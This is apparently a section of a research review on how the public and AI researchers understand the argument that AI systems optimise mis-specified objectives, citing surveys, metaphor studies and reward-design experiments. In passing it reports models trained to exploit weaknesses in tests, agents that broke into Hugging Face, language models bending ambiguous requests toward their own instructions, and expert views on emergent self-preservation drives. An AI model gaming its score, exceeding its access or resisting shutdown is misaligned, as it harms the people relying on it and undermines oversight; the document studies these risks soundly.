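When Americans choose from a list of explanations, they most often say that a chatbot looks up stored answers. The argument about objectives hardly applies to such a system, because looking up an answer does not involve searching for whatever scores best. Researchers have studied these beliefs with knowledge questions, which test whether people understand how chatbots work, and with metaphors and interviews, which record how people picture chatbots without marking them right or wrong. None of these studies tests whether people understand the argument about objectives.

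### A survey with right and wrong answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Their report, *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI – and an Appetite for Regulation*, focused on attitudes, but they released the full data. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), the education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the survey's knowledge questions.

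Of the respondents, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew how.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
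| | Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on answers that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Guessing would give 25%, and the survey's margin of error is 3.2 points, so 28% is not clearly better than guessing. The answers weren't random, though, because 45% of people chose the database answer, more than guessing would produce.

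Regular users did no better on the second question. Among them, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. They did better than non-users on the first question, about learning, as did graduates and young people, while older people tended to choose handwritten rules. At least 11% of all adults must have answered the first question correctly and the second wrongly. Some of them may picture a system that has stored everything it read and looks up answers there. That picture is coherent, and a person could use a chatbot every day without noticing anything that contradicts it.

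People who have no idea how an AI system works can also pick one up from a survey's list of answer options. *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (Aji, Amriani and colleagues, 2026) asked teachers between September and November 2025 to explain in their own words what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. Of the 130 teachers whose answers were analysed, 69.2% gave a vague reply that largely restated the question, for example that ChatGPT processes the instructions and produces text. Another 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database. Only 4.6% used technical terms, and some of these said only that ChatGPT "uses NLP [natural language processing] techniques". The remaining 4.6% said that it learns its users' habits.

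The researchers recruited these teachers through their own contacts, so the shares don't describe Indonesian teachers in general, let alone Americans. Still, the contrast suggests that many of the 45% in the American survey had no settled belief about databases and, having to choose something, picked the most familiar option on the list. If so, a good explanation would meet less resistance than one would expect from the 45% figure, because most of them would have no firm belief to give up.

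Mishra also reports that 51% knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI, and concludes that the other half don't know AI can make things up. But the question only tested whether people knew the term. Of those surveyed, 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Three months earlier, researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute had asked 1,503 Americans about the same thing in plain language. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority thought generative AI at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist, and 70% thought it at least sometimes makes mistakes. Evidently, many people who don't know the term do know that chatbots invent things.

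People can learn from experience that a chatbot gives false answers and still believe that it looks them up. The two surveys together suggest that people know more about what goes wrong with AI systems than about the causes, and the argument about objectives concerns the causes.

### Whether "guessing the next words" is a good answer

Researchers commonly treat next-word prediction as the correct answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants received an explanation of how language models work and then took a short test. One question asked how the models generate text. The correct option was repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, and the wrong options were copying, using search engines and following strict rules. The wrong options are good ones because they match mistakes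 people make. Another question asked for the name of the mechanism that handles context, "attention", which a participant could get right just by remembering the word.

Next-word prediction is an accurate account of how a chatbot produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the program adds one of the more likely fragments, and the process repeats. Someone who knows this can see why a chatbot can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

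The account leaves out what developers trained the model to achieve. They first train it to predict text from books, websites and other sources. Then they train it further on sample answers, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a test. This later training changes which words the model is likely to produce. If the score rewards any code that passes the test, training can make the model more likely to write code that exploits a weakness in the test. The model still produces one fragment of text at a time, as a chess program produces one move at a time. But anyone predicting the chess program's moves has to know that its programmers built it to win.

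The answers that the survey counted as wrong also contain some truth. Many chatbots now search the web and list the pages they used, so a respondent who has seen this has a reason to choose "looking up". The 23% who thought that people typed in answers to questions were describing a real part of the later training, though far from all of it. But it is wrong to think that an exact answer already exists and only needs to be found. A chatbot that searches still composes its reply, which can misreport the page it cites.

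*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how slogans about these models can turn into folk theories, which are informal explanations that people use to understand a technology and decide how to act towards it. Such theories are partial and often unspoken, and researchers and policymakers can hold them alongside technical knowledge. "It only predicts the next word" could easily become one. People who rely on it may wrongly infer that a language model cannot carry out a plan or do damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also produced text piece by piece, and some of that text was computer commands.

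So the 28% who chose the correct answer know something useful about chatbots, but their answer doesn't show that they know about scores or rewards. Some of them may be less able to follow the argument than someone who chose the wrong answer but knows that companies train chatbots to please their users.

### Metaphors for AI

Multiple-choice questions limit people to the views of AI that the question writers thought of. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They collected replies from about 1,000 people, recruited online, in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing replies that ChatGPT appeared to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

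No single picture dominated. The most common were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Another 5% chose a library or encyclopedia. Search engines and libraries together make up about 14%, well below the 45% who chose the database in the later survey. This is another sign that question wording affects how many people seem to hold the retrieval picture.

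Participants were told that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking, so their answers do not measure comprehension. A person who compares AI to a search engine may be describing the experience of typing a question and getting a reply, without having any view about how AI works.

Two of the smaller groups come closer to the argument about objectives. About 2% of participants compared AI to an animal, and one of them described teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it for doing good things. This is a fair description of training by reward, including its risk, since the dog may learn to perform for the reward. About 4% chose a genie or another magical figure. The genie of folk tales is a familiar illustration of misspecification because it grants a wish exactly as worded. But Cheng and colleagues found that people who chose this metaphor were mostly thinking of magical powers, and none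 of the examples they print is about a badly worded wish.

Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. The share of metaphors that the researchers counted as human-like rose by 34%. Their measure of warmth rose by 41%, and their measure of competence fell by 8%.

A rise in the first of these figures doesn't necessarily mean that more people believe AI has a mind. The researchers calculated it with a language model, which estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". A participant who chose "assistant" because ChatGPT drafts her letters raises the figure even if she doesn't believe that ChatGPT thinks or feels. The figures show that people increasingly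 compared AI to human roles, as one would expect when more of them were giving it office work. They stop in August 2024, before AI agents became common.

Cheng and colleagues then checked how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. Demographic details, the date and how much a person used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 types of metaphor explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness a further 6%, which left most of the variation unexplained. People who chose "brain" or "god" tended to trust AI more, and people who chose "thief" trusted it less. Each participant gave the metaphor and the trust ratings in the same session, so the researchers draw no conclusion about cause. Thinking of AI as a wise friend may lead a person to trust it, or she may describe it that way because she trusts it.

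### What people say in interviews

Interviews suit vague ideas better than surveys do, because interviewers can ask people what they mean. Before chatbots, the main finding was that people knew little about the subject. The Royal Society reported in 2017 that only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later found that about a quarter of British adults thought AI meant robots. In 50 interviews for *I Don’t Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?* (Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau, 2021), people's ideas of AI ranged from a simple automatic device to an agent in full control.

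*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Maryland, compared interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 experts who worked on AI. Both groups described AI mainly by comparing it with humans, and both raised ethical questions about the people who make and use it. The researchers concluded that the two groups had similar perceptions but expressed them slightly differently.

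This result does not show that the public understands AI as well as experts do. The interviewers asked people what AI does well, whether they trust it and how they would define it. They had no set question about how a system arrives at an output or what its developers trained it to achieve, which is where expert knowledge should matter most. The public group was also unusually well educated. According to Jensen and colleagues' appendix, 20 of the 25 had at least a bachelor's degree, though none rated their knowledge of AI as high. If experts also compare AI with people when they talk about it, a listener can't tell from such comparisons alone whether a speaker understands the system.

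In interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, watched people in the US and India who use chatbots every week and asked them to think aloud. These interviewees also had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fell back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". CNTI judged that some used these words only as shorthand, while for others the words seemed to add to a misunderstanding.

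Interviewees generally assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it listed and that its answer matched them, so few clicked through to check. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". In these accounts, a chatbot is both humanlike and a retrieval system, like a librarian who has read every book, which is almost exactly what one participant in the metaphor study wrote.

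CNTI corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots work from patterns and algorithms and do not reason. This is too simple for systems that work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and specialists disagree about whether to call that reasoning. The argument about objectives doesn't depend on the answer. It matters more whether people who hear "the system thinks" also imagine that it cares or resents. Everyday speech is weak evidence that they do, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start. But Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a small poll in which 37% of Americans said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions.

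*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found in focus groups that laypeople formed their ideas of how AI works by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. All three can mislead, because "learning" suggests school, a chatbot's replies look like a person's, and the familiar object most like a chatbot is a search box.

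People also form a picture only of the part of the system that concerns them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini and then draw where their data went. Some treated the chatbot as a representative of the company behind it. The participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT working with outside services than of Gemini working with Google's own, and they trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more. The drawings show companies and flows of personal data because the researchers asked about those, and a person could draw them accurately without knowing how the chatbot produces its sentences.

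*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some interviewees did not know how chatbots remember earlier conversations. One participant said, "I don't know how it works", and people with different technical backgrounds shared this uncertainty. One AI researcher had never used the memory feature. An expert in one area of AI may have only a layperson's understanding of another.

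### How each picture explains a failure

Mental models matter for AI risk mainly because people use them to explain what goes wrong. Suppose the delivery planner starts giving drivers 14-hour shifts. The table shows how a person with each mental model would probably explain this and what they would do about it. The table is inferred from what each mental model contains, and no study in this section has tested it as a whole.

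| Picture of the system | Likely explanation of the 14-hour shifts | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that programmers wrote | A programmer made a mistake or wanted long shifts | Fix the bug or find the culprit |
| A store of answers | Somebody entered a wrong schedule | Correct the entry |
| A mind like a person's | The planner dislikes the drivers or doesn't care about them | Stop trusting it |
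| A guesser | The planner made a bad guess | Check its output and wait for a better version |
| A search, or training, that favours whatever scores best | Long shifts scored best because the score left out drivers' hours | Change the score and look for other omissions |

The pictures also lead people to expect different things from progress. Better programmers write fewer bugs, a larger database has fewer gaps, and a better guesser is right more often, so people with any of these three pictures should expect failures to become rarer as AI improves. Only people with the last picture have a reason to expect that a more capable planner might do more harm while getting the same score, as happened with schedule C.

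Some evidence supports the row on stored answers. Several people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues did not check a chatbot's answers because of where they thought the answers came from, and one trusted it because "it has access to the entire internet". Another respondent with a similar picture called AI inaccurate because it gets information from Reddit and other places where anyone can post. Both judged the answer by the quality of the source. CNTI's interviewees likewise worried that chatbots might use old or partial information, as a library might. None of these people considered that a chatbot with perfect sources might still give a bad answer because of what its developers trained it to do. These remarks are only examples, and nobody counted how often each picture went with each explanation.

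*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the best evidence for the row on minds, a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, people with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and some became afraid of AI in general. This supports the idea that background knowledge affects how people explain a failure. It doesn't isolate the effect of the mental model, because experienced users differ from novices in many other ways, such as having already seen a lot of nonsense. Neither group explained the nonsense in terms of an objective. Experienced users were probably right to call it an error, but the same habit would lead them to dismiss a failure that came from the score and would happen again.

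People may also think about different systems in different ways. Someone who thinks chatbots look up answers might explain a scheduling program differently, and the surveys asked only about chatbots. Someone who believes programmers write all the rules could still understand the problem in the delivery example. A person did write the score by hand there, so it would be enough to explain that one of the rules is "choose the schedule with the lowest average time".

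Someone who correctly answers that a language model predicts the next word may still misunderstand the Hugging Face attack. They may attribute it to bad guesses and expect the next model to guess better. To explain the attack as METR did, they need to know that the agents were being scored and that the scoring could have led to what the agents did.

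## What do people grasp about objectives and optimisation?

People may know that a system optimises a score, and even what the score measures, without foreseeing how the system will raise it. A direct test would be to describe a badly stated objective to people with no technical training and ask them to predict the result. We know of no such test, though one may exist, so the evidence is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which people set the rewards themselves, and it suggests that people usually expect a learner to work out what they mean.

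### Rewards as messages

In a hypothetical example, a trainer wants a robot to go through a door five steps away. She gives it 1 point for each step towards the door and 0 for each step back. If the robot walks to the door, the exercise ends and it earns 5 points. If it walks back and forth for 100 steps, half of them towards the door, it earns 50.

A time limit does little to help. With 100 steps, the robot can shuttle for 94, walk to the door in the next five and finish with 52 points. Making later points count for less doesn't help much either. If each point is worth 80% of what it would have been worth one step earlier, walking straight in is worth about 3.4 points, but walking four steps and then shuttling in front of the door forever is worth about 3.9.

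The trainer can fix the score by subtracting 1 point for each step back. A step back and a step forward then cancel out, and the robot cannot get more than 5 points. Subtracting half a point is not enough, because 100 steps back and forth would still earn 25.

The original rewards make sense as messages. Each point means that the robot is going the right way, and a learner that interprets the points this way will go through the door. The rewards fail only when the learner treats points as something to collect.

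*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which of these two learners people have in mind when they teach. Participants recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house in the far corner of a nine-tile grid and keep out of a garden.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They responded to each move on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers then checked whether each person's responses would let a dog that cared only about rewards earn a net gain by walking in a loop. The responses of 36 of the 39 people allowed at least one such loop.

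Most of these people had understood the task. Fifteen of the 39 broadly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction, although 11 of them had mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand.

Ho and colleagues also asked whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback to no feedback. Of the 39 people, 32 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises. In a repeat with 80 people and different labels on the scale, 49 rewarded a loop through the garden that they themselves judged a dog would find worthwhile. Many people could therefore add up rewards when asked, but didn't while teaching.

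People gave smaller rewards as a dog improved. After two perfect days, the largest loop still earned an average of 0.67 (on a scale where treats counted as 1). In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. By then the trainers may have no longer thought praise was necessary, which would have removed the loop without their noticing it.

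The last set of experiments matters most, because people could watch their rewards fail. In each of three versions, 180 participants each trained one of six programs for ten simulated days. Two versions presented the program as a dog and one as a four-year-old boy. Two of the six programs treated feedback as information about which action was right, and the other four maximised it. Participants believed their bonus depended on how well the program did afterwards.

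Participants successfully trained the programs that read feedback as a message. The programs that treated feedback as a reward to maximise learned to stay on the path, but they often walked back and forth to collect more rewards and never went in. All six programs could be taught the task, since simulated trainers who mainly rewarded arrival had succeeded with them. Participants did not reduce their rewards for early steps any more when a program was exploiting those rewards than when it was not. In one version, they gave larger rewards to the programs that were better at planning ahead.

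Ho and colleagues observed that the better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people tended to be at training it. This is the same pattern as in the delivery example, where a better planner did more damage with the same score. Participants were exposed to this pattern for ten days and, on the whole, did not respond to it.

The experiments do not show that people cannot understand a reward-maximiser, because nobody told the participants that they were training one. Real children also respond to more than the number of treats they receive. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it carries a message. Teaching by signals therefore makes sense with people, who usually want to know what a signal means.

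It is less clear how far the habit extends to software. Ho and colleagues measured how people teach, not whether they understand the argument about objectives or worry about AI. People might be more careful with a program that looks like one, and a chatbot that replies in friendly sentences seems more likely to bring out the habit than a spreadsheet. An obvious next experiment would be to tell half the participants that the learner only collects points and see whether they change the rewards they give.

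### Specialists make similar mistakes

Training in reinforcement learning does not reliably solve the problem. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people at four US research universities for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so few had long careers behind them.

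Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available programs could learn from it, but nearly everyone chose something more complicated.

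Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to express the task, meaning that the best behaviour under those rewards differed from what the participant wanted in at least some layouts of the grid. The rewards worked for 25 of the 30 when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The table shows one participant's faulty rewards next to what actually counts in the task.

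| State of the agent | Participant's reward per step | What the task counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

This participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. Each number seems reasonable by itself, but an agent that maximises the total should stay at the water and drink forever. It earns 0.3 for most steps there, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

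About 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. The dog trainers had also judged one step at a time, but this was more understandable because they did not know what kind of learner they were training, while the specialists had chosen the learning program themselves.

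The specialists could train an agent, watch it and revise their numbers, and they tried about four sets each. Half of them explicitly noticed an error. But revision did not always help. Twenty-two people tried several sets and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, but 15 of them had already tried another set that did much better with at least one standard learning program.

Trial and error is also normal outside the laboratory exercise. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. So specialists often discover what their objective left out by watching the system do something they didn't want.

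According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and a new objective should not be trusted even after extensive testing. But people can expect a loophole without being able to find it. More than half of Booth and colleagues' participants overlooked a fault in a set of four numbers, so a layperson who can't say where a particular objective will fail may still understand the argument.

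In a fair test, researchers would show people the possible actions and their scores, as in the delivery example, and ask which action the system picks. They could then show people an objective with no visible fault and ask whether they would trust it after a week of successful trials. The second question is closer to testing what voters and legislators need to know. Someone who believes that competent engineers write complete objectives will reject the argument at its second step, even if they can read a table of scores well.

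Booth and colleagues studied a single task under time pressure and had no lay comparison group, so their experiment can't show whether training helps. It does show that people who have taken a course in the subject, or even done research in it, can still make many mistakes.

### What a feed is trying to achieve

Most people encounter systems that serve someone else's objective, such as social media feeds. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that many Facebook users did not know that a program was choosing the posts they saw. Even when users learn this, it remains unclear what they think the program is choosing the posts for.

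To answer that, a user has to distinguish three things. The company's aim might be advertising revenue. The program tries to raise a proxy it can measure, such as clicks, comments or minutes watched. The user's own interests might be to hear from her friends and go to bed on time. The argument about objectives is about the gaps between these, so a user who treats them as one thing will miss it.

Suppose an interviewer asks users why their feed showed them a post that made them furious. These answers are invented.

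| Answer | What the user has in mind |
|---|---|
| "The company makes money from adverts." | The company's aim, but not how the program serves it |
| "It worked out that I would comment." | The proxy |
| "It thinks I like that sort of thing." | A proxy that matches the user's interests |
| "Somebody there wants us all angry." | Deliberate harm |

The second answer is closest to the argument, and it would be even closer if the user added that she would rather not have seen the post. The first answer is true and can easily pass for understanding, but a person who distrusts large companies could give it about almost any product, including ones that optimise nothing. The difference affects what people would do about the problem, because replacing greedy or malicious managers with decent ones will not change a feed that still ranks posts by predicted comments.

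Even a user who gives the second answer may not connect it with AI risk, since most Americans in the 2018 survey did not count online recommendations as AI. She could understand misspecification from her own experience of online recommendations and still think AI risk is about robots.

### Goals without feelings

People who think about robots may believe that a machine must feel before it can want anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how people respond to autonomy and to sentience. It defines autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

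In four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about an invented assistant called Corion that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. In the sentient version, it enjoyed the breeze and felt content for a long time afterwards. The contrasting versions stated that Corion could do none of this. Participants then rated Corion's capacities and answered questions about AI in general, including whether it may harm future generations.

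| Experiment | Participants | What the descriptions varied | Effect on perceived harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy and sentience independently | Autonomy raised it; sentience had no detectable effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | The same, without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | Autonomy raised it very slightly; sentience had no detectable effect |

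The questions about harm measure whether people accept a general claim that AI is dangerous, not how worried they are or whether they understand how the danger would arise. Autonomy had small effects on the answers. In the first experiment, it raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in the fourth it accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in answers. It had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this.

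In the third and fourth experiments, participants who read that Corion was autonomous but could not feel rated it as much more autonomous than participants who read that it was neither autonomous nor able to feel. The autonomy scale included the ability to decide its own goals. So people can attribute goals to a machine without attributing feelings to it, at least when somebody has described it to them that way.

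However, people tend to assume an AI has feelings when a description doesn't mention them. In the first experiment, describing only Corion's autonomy raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100. Describing only its sentience raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. When the descriptions covered both, each trait had much less effect on ratings of the other. This comparison needs some caution because it is between separate experiments, and the first two seem to date from before ChatGPT. It still suggests that simply stating that the system need not feel anything would improve any explanation of AI risk.

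Corion's autonomy also differs from what the argument describes. Corion drops the task people gave it and picks another, whereas the delivery planner sticks to its task and never chooses a goal. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it might choose its own goals would be reassured to hear that the planner can't, even though the drivers would still work 14 hours. The experiments lack a version in which Corion has no feelings and can't choose its goals, but pursues the goal it was given at the expense of everything else. Comparing that version with the others would show how people react to the argument itself.

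### Wishes, loopholes and targets

One objection is that people already understand specification gaming but don't use the specialists' term for it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) claims that everyone has experienced it, even people who have never heard the term. Folk tales are full of wishes that come true exactly as worded. Anyone who has worked in a call centre with a target for short calls can guess that callers with long problems may be rushed or cut off.

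Even young children know that they can do what a parent says without doing what the parent wants. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that children often exploit such loopholes. A workshop version, *Loopholes*, reports that this behaviour starts at around five or six years old. These are parents' reports about people, so they establish that the idea is familiar, but not that anyone applies it to machines.

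The familiar version may even mislead. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists what a person must do to exploit a loophole: represent their own goals, infer the other person's, recognise that the two conflict and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. A child who is told to eat three more bites and takes three tiny ones has done all of this. The delivery planner exploits a loophole without any of these steps, because it only compares scores and neither has nor needs information about what the firm meant.

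People who think about AI by analogy with children and genies will therefore look for cunning. They may conclude that a scheduling program is too simple to be dangerous because it shows none, or that a system they do think is cunning bears a grudge. In both cases they are judging the machine's character and overlooking its objective, which is where the fault lies.

The comparison with people works better for a modern chatbot than for a planner. The same paper reports that when language models had instructions that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request, they selectively misread the request in favour of their instructions, which is quite close to what the child does. Someone who understands AI only by comparison with people would therefore predict the chatbot's behaviour reasonably well but the planner's badly.

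Attitudes to loopholes could also carry over to AI. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which adults and children judged using a loophole to have milder consequences than open refusal. If people feel the same about AI, they may see a system that follows the letter of its objective as a nuisance, less serious than one that disobeys, even though the argument about objectives is that following the letter causes the harm.

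Targets at work are a better comparison than wishes, since the damage comes from what the target leaves out and grows as managers push harder to meet it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar parallel with corporations that pursue profit by legal but immoral means, and argues that it makes reward hacking by AI easier to see. That is plausible, but the paper did not test it on readers. The parallel also has a weakness, because employees know when they are gaming a target, and many hold back out of decency or fear of the boss. A manager may reasonably respond by hiring more honest people, but there is no equivalent remedy for a program that only compares scores.

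The existing evidence gives the objection little support. Most of the adults who trained virtual dogs had presumably heard a story about a badly worded wish, but they still rewarded loops. In the study of metaphors, people who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of its magical powers. However, neither study reminded people of the relevant stories, so they may have had the idea and not thought of it. A proper test would have to separate people who lack the idea from people who have it but don't apply it.

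Researchers could do this with a new case that resembles neither a wish nor a workplace. The questions below are invented.

| Case | Correct prediction | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A program directs cars so as to maximise average speed on a motorway. | It may hold cars back at the entrances, where waiting doesn't count. | It will do what its designers had in mind. |
| A better version can search more options with the same objective. | The average speed will not fall, and the queues at the entrances may grow. | Drivers will be better off. |
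| The objective is now average journey time, including the wait. | It will hold cars back only if journeys get shorter on average. | It will find a way to harm drivers anyway. |

One group would first read a tale about a wish, another would read about a workplace target, and a control group would read something unrelated. If the first two groups did better than the control group without being told that the story was relevant, that would suggest people can apply the idea to AI on their own. If they did better only after a hint, people would have the idea but need help using it, which teachers and journalists could address much more easily than complete ignorance. The third case is included to identify people who predict harm from any AI, since that habit alone would give them the right answer in the first case and perhaps the second.

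## Do AI researchers and policymakers know the argument better than the public?

AI researchers know far more than most people about how developers train systems, but many say they don't know one of the main concepts in the argument about objectives. In a survey, most researchers who read a summary of the argument agreed that it pointed at an important problem. Neither result shows whether researchers understand the argument, because nobody asked them to restate it or apply it to a new case. Many specialists wrote faulty reward functions for a simple task, so it isn't safe to assume that researchers could do either.

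### Who knows the term "instrumental convergence"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had published on machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the results for the four concepts from AI safety.

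| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different objectives tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
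| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the fourth step of the argument. The paper's abstract misreports its results by stating that only 21% of the experts had heard of it. That 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The real figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the name but knew nothing more.

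These ratings measure awareness and confidence, so they are a poor guide to who understands the idea. In another of Field's items, 43% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Most people who train models do something close to that, even if they don't know the term.

Just over half of respondents (51%) also accepted something like the fourth step, agreeing that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Only about 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for that step, so some of those who agreed must have been unfamiliar with it.

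Agreeing with Field's statement doesn't show that respondents had worked out the reasoning themselves. The statement mentions drives that emerge spontaneously, which sounds more like an animal's instinct for survival than a means to an objective. A respondent who expects machines to become afraid of death would agree with it, while one who knows the argument well might disagree because of the word "spontaneously".

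### Tools and agents

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table shows six of the statements in shortened form.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
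|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
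| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought AI would remain a tool were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. They also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less of the safety vocabulary. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. He contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect AI to have self-preservation drives, think researchers should be concerned and prefer to wait longer for AGI.

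The two views are patterns in the answers, not separate groups of people. Of the respondents, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That is reasonable, because someone can think the press exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously.

The professions disagreed much less about self-preservation than about the off switch. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on self-preservation and academics 3.35, but on the off switch they averaged 1.29 and 2.93. Taken at face value, this puts the main disagreement at the fifth step, where correction becomes hard. However, the safety researchers' averages all equal a whole number divided by seven, after rounding (1.29 is 9/7), so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the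 sample came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

### Does unfamiliarity make researchers sceptical?

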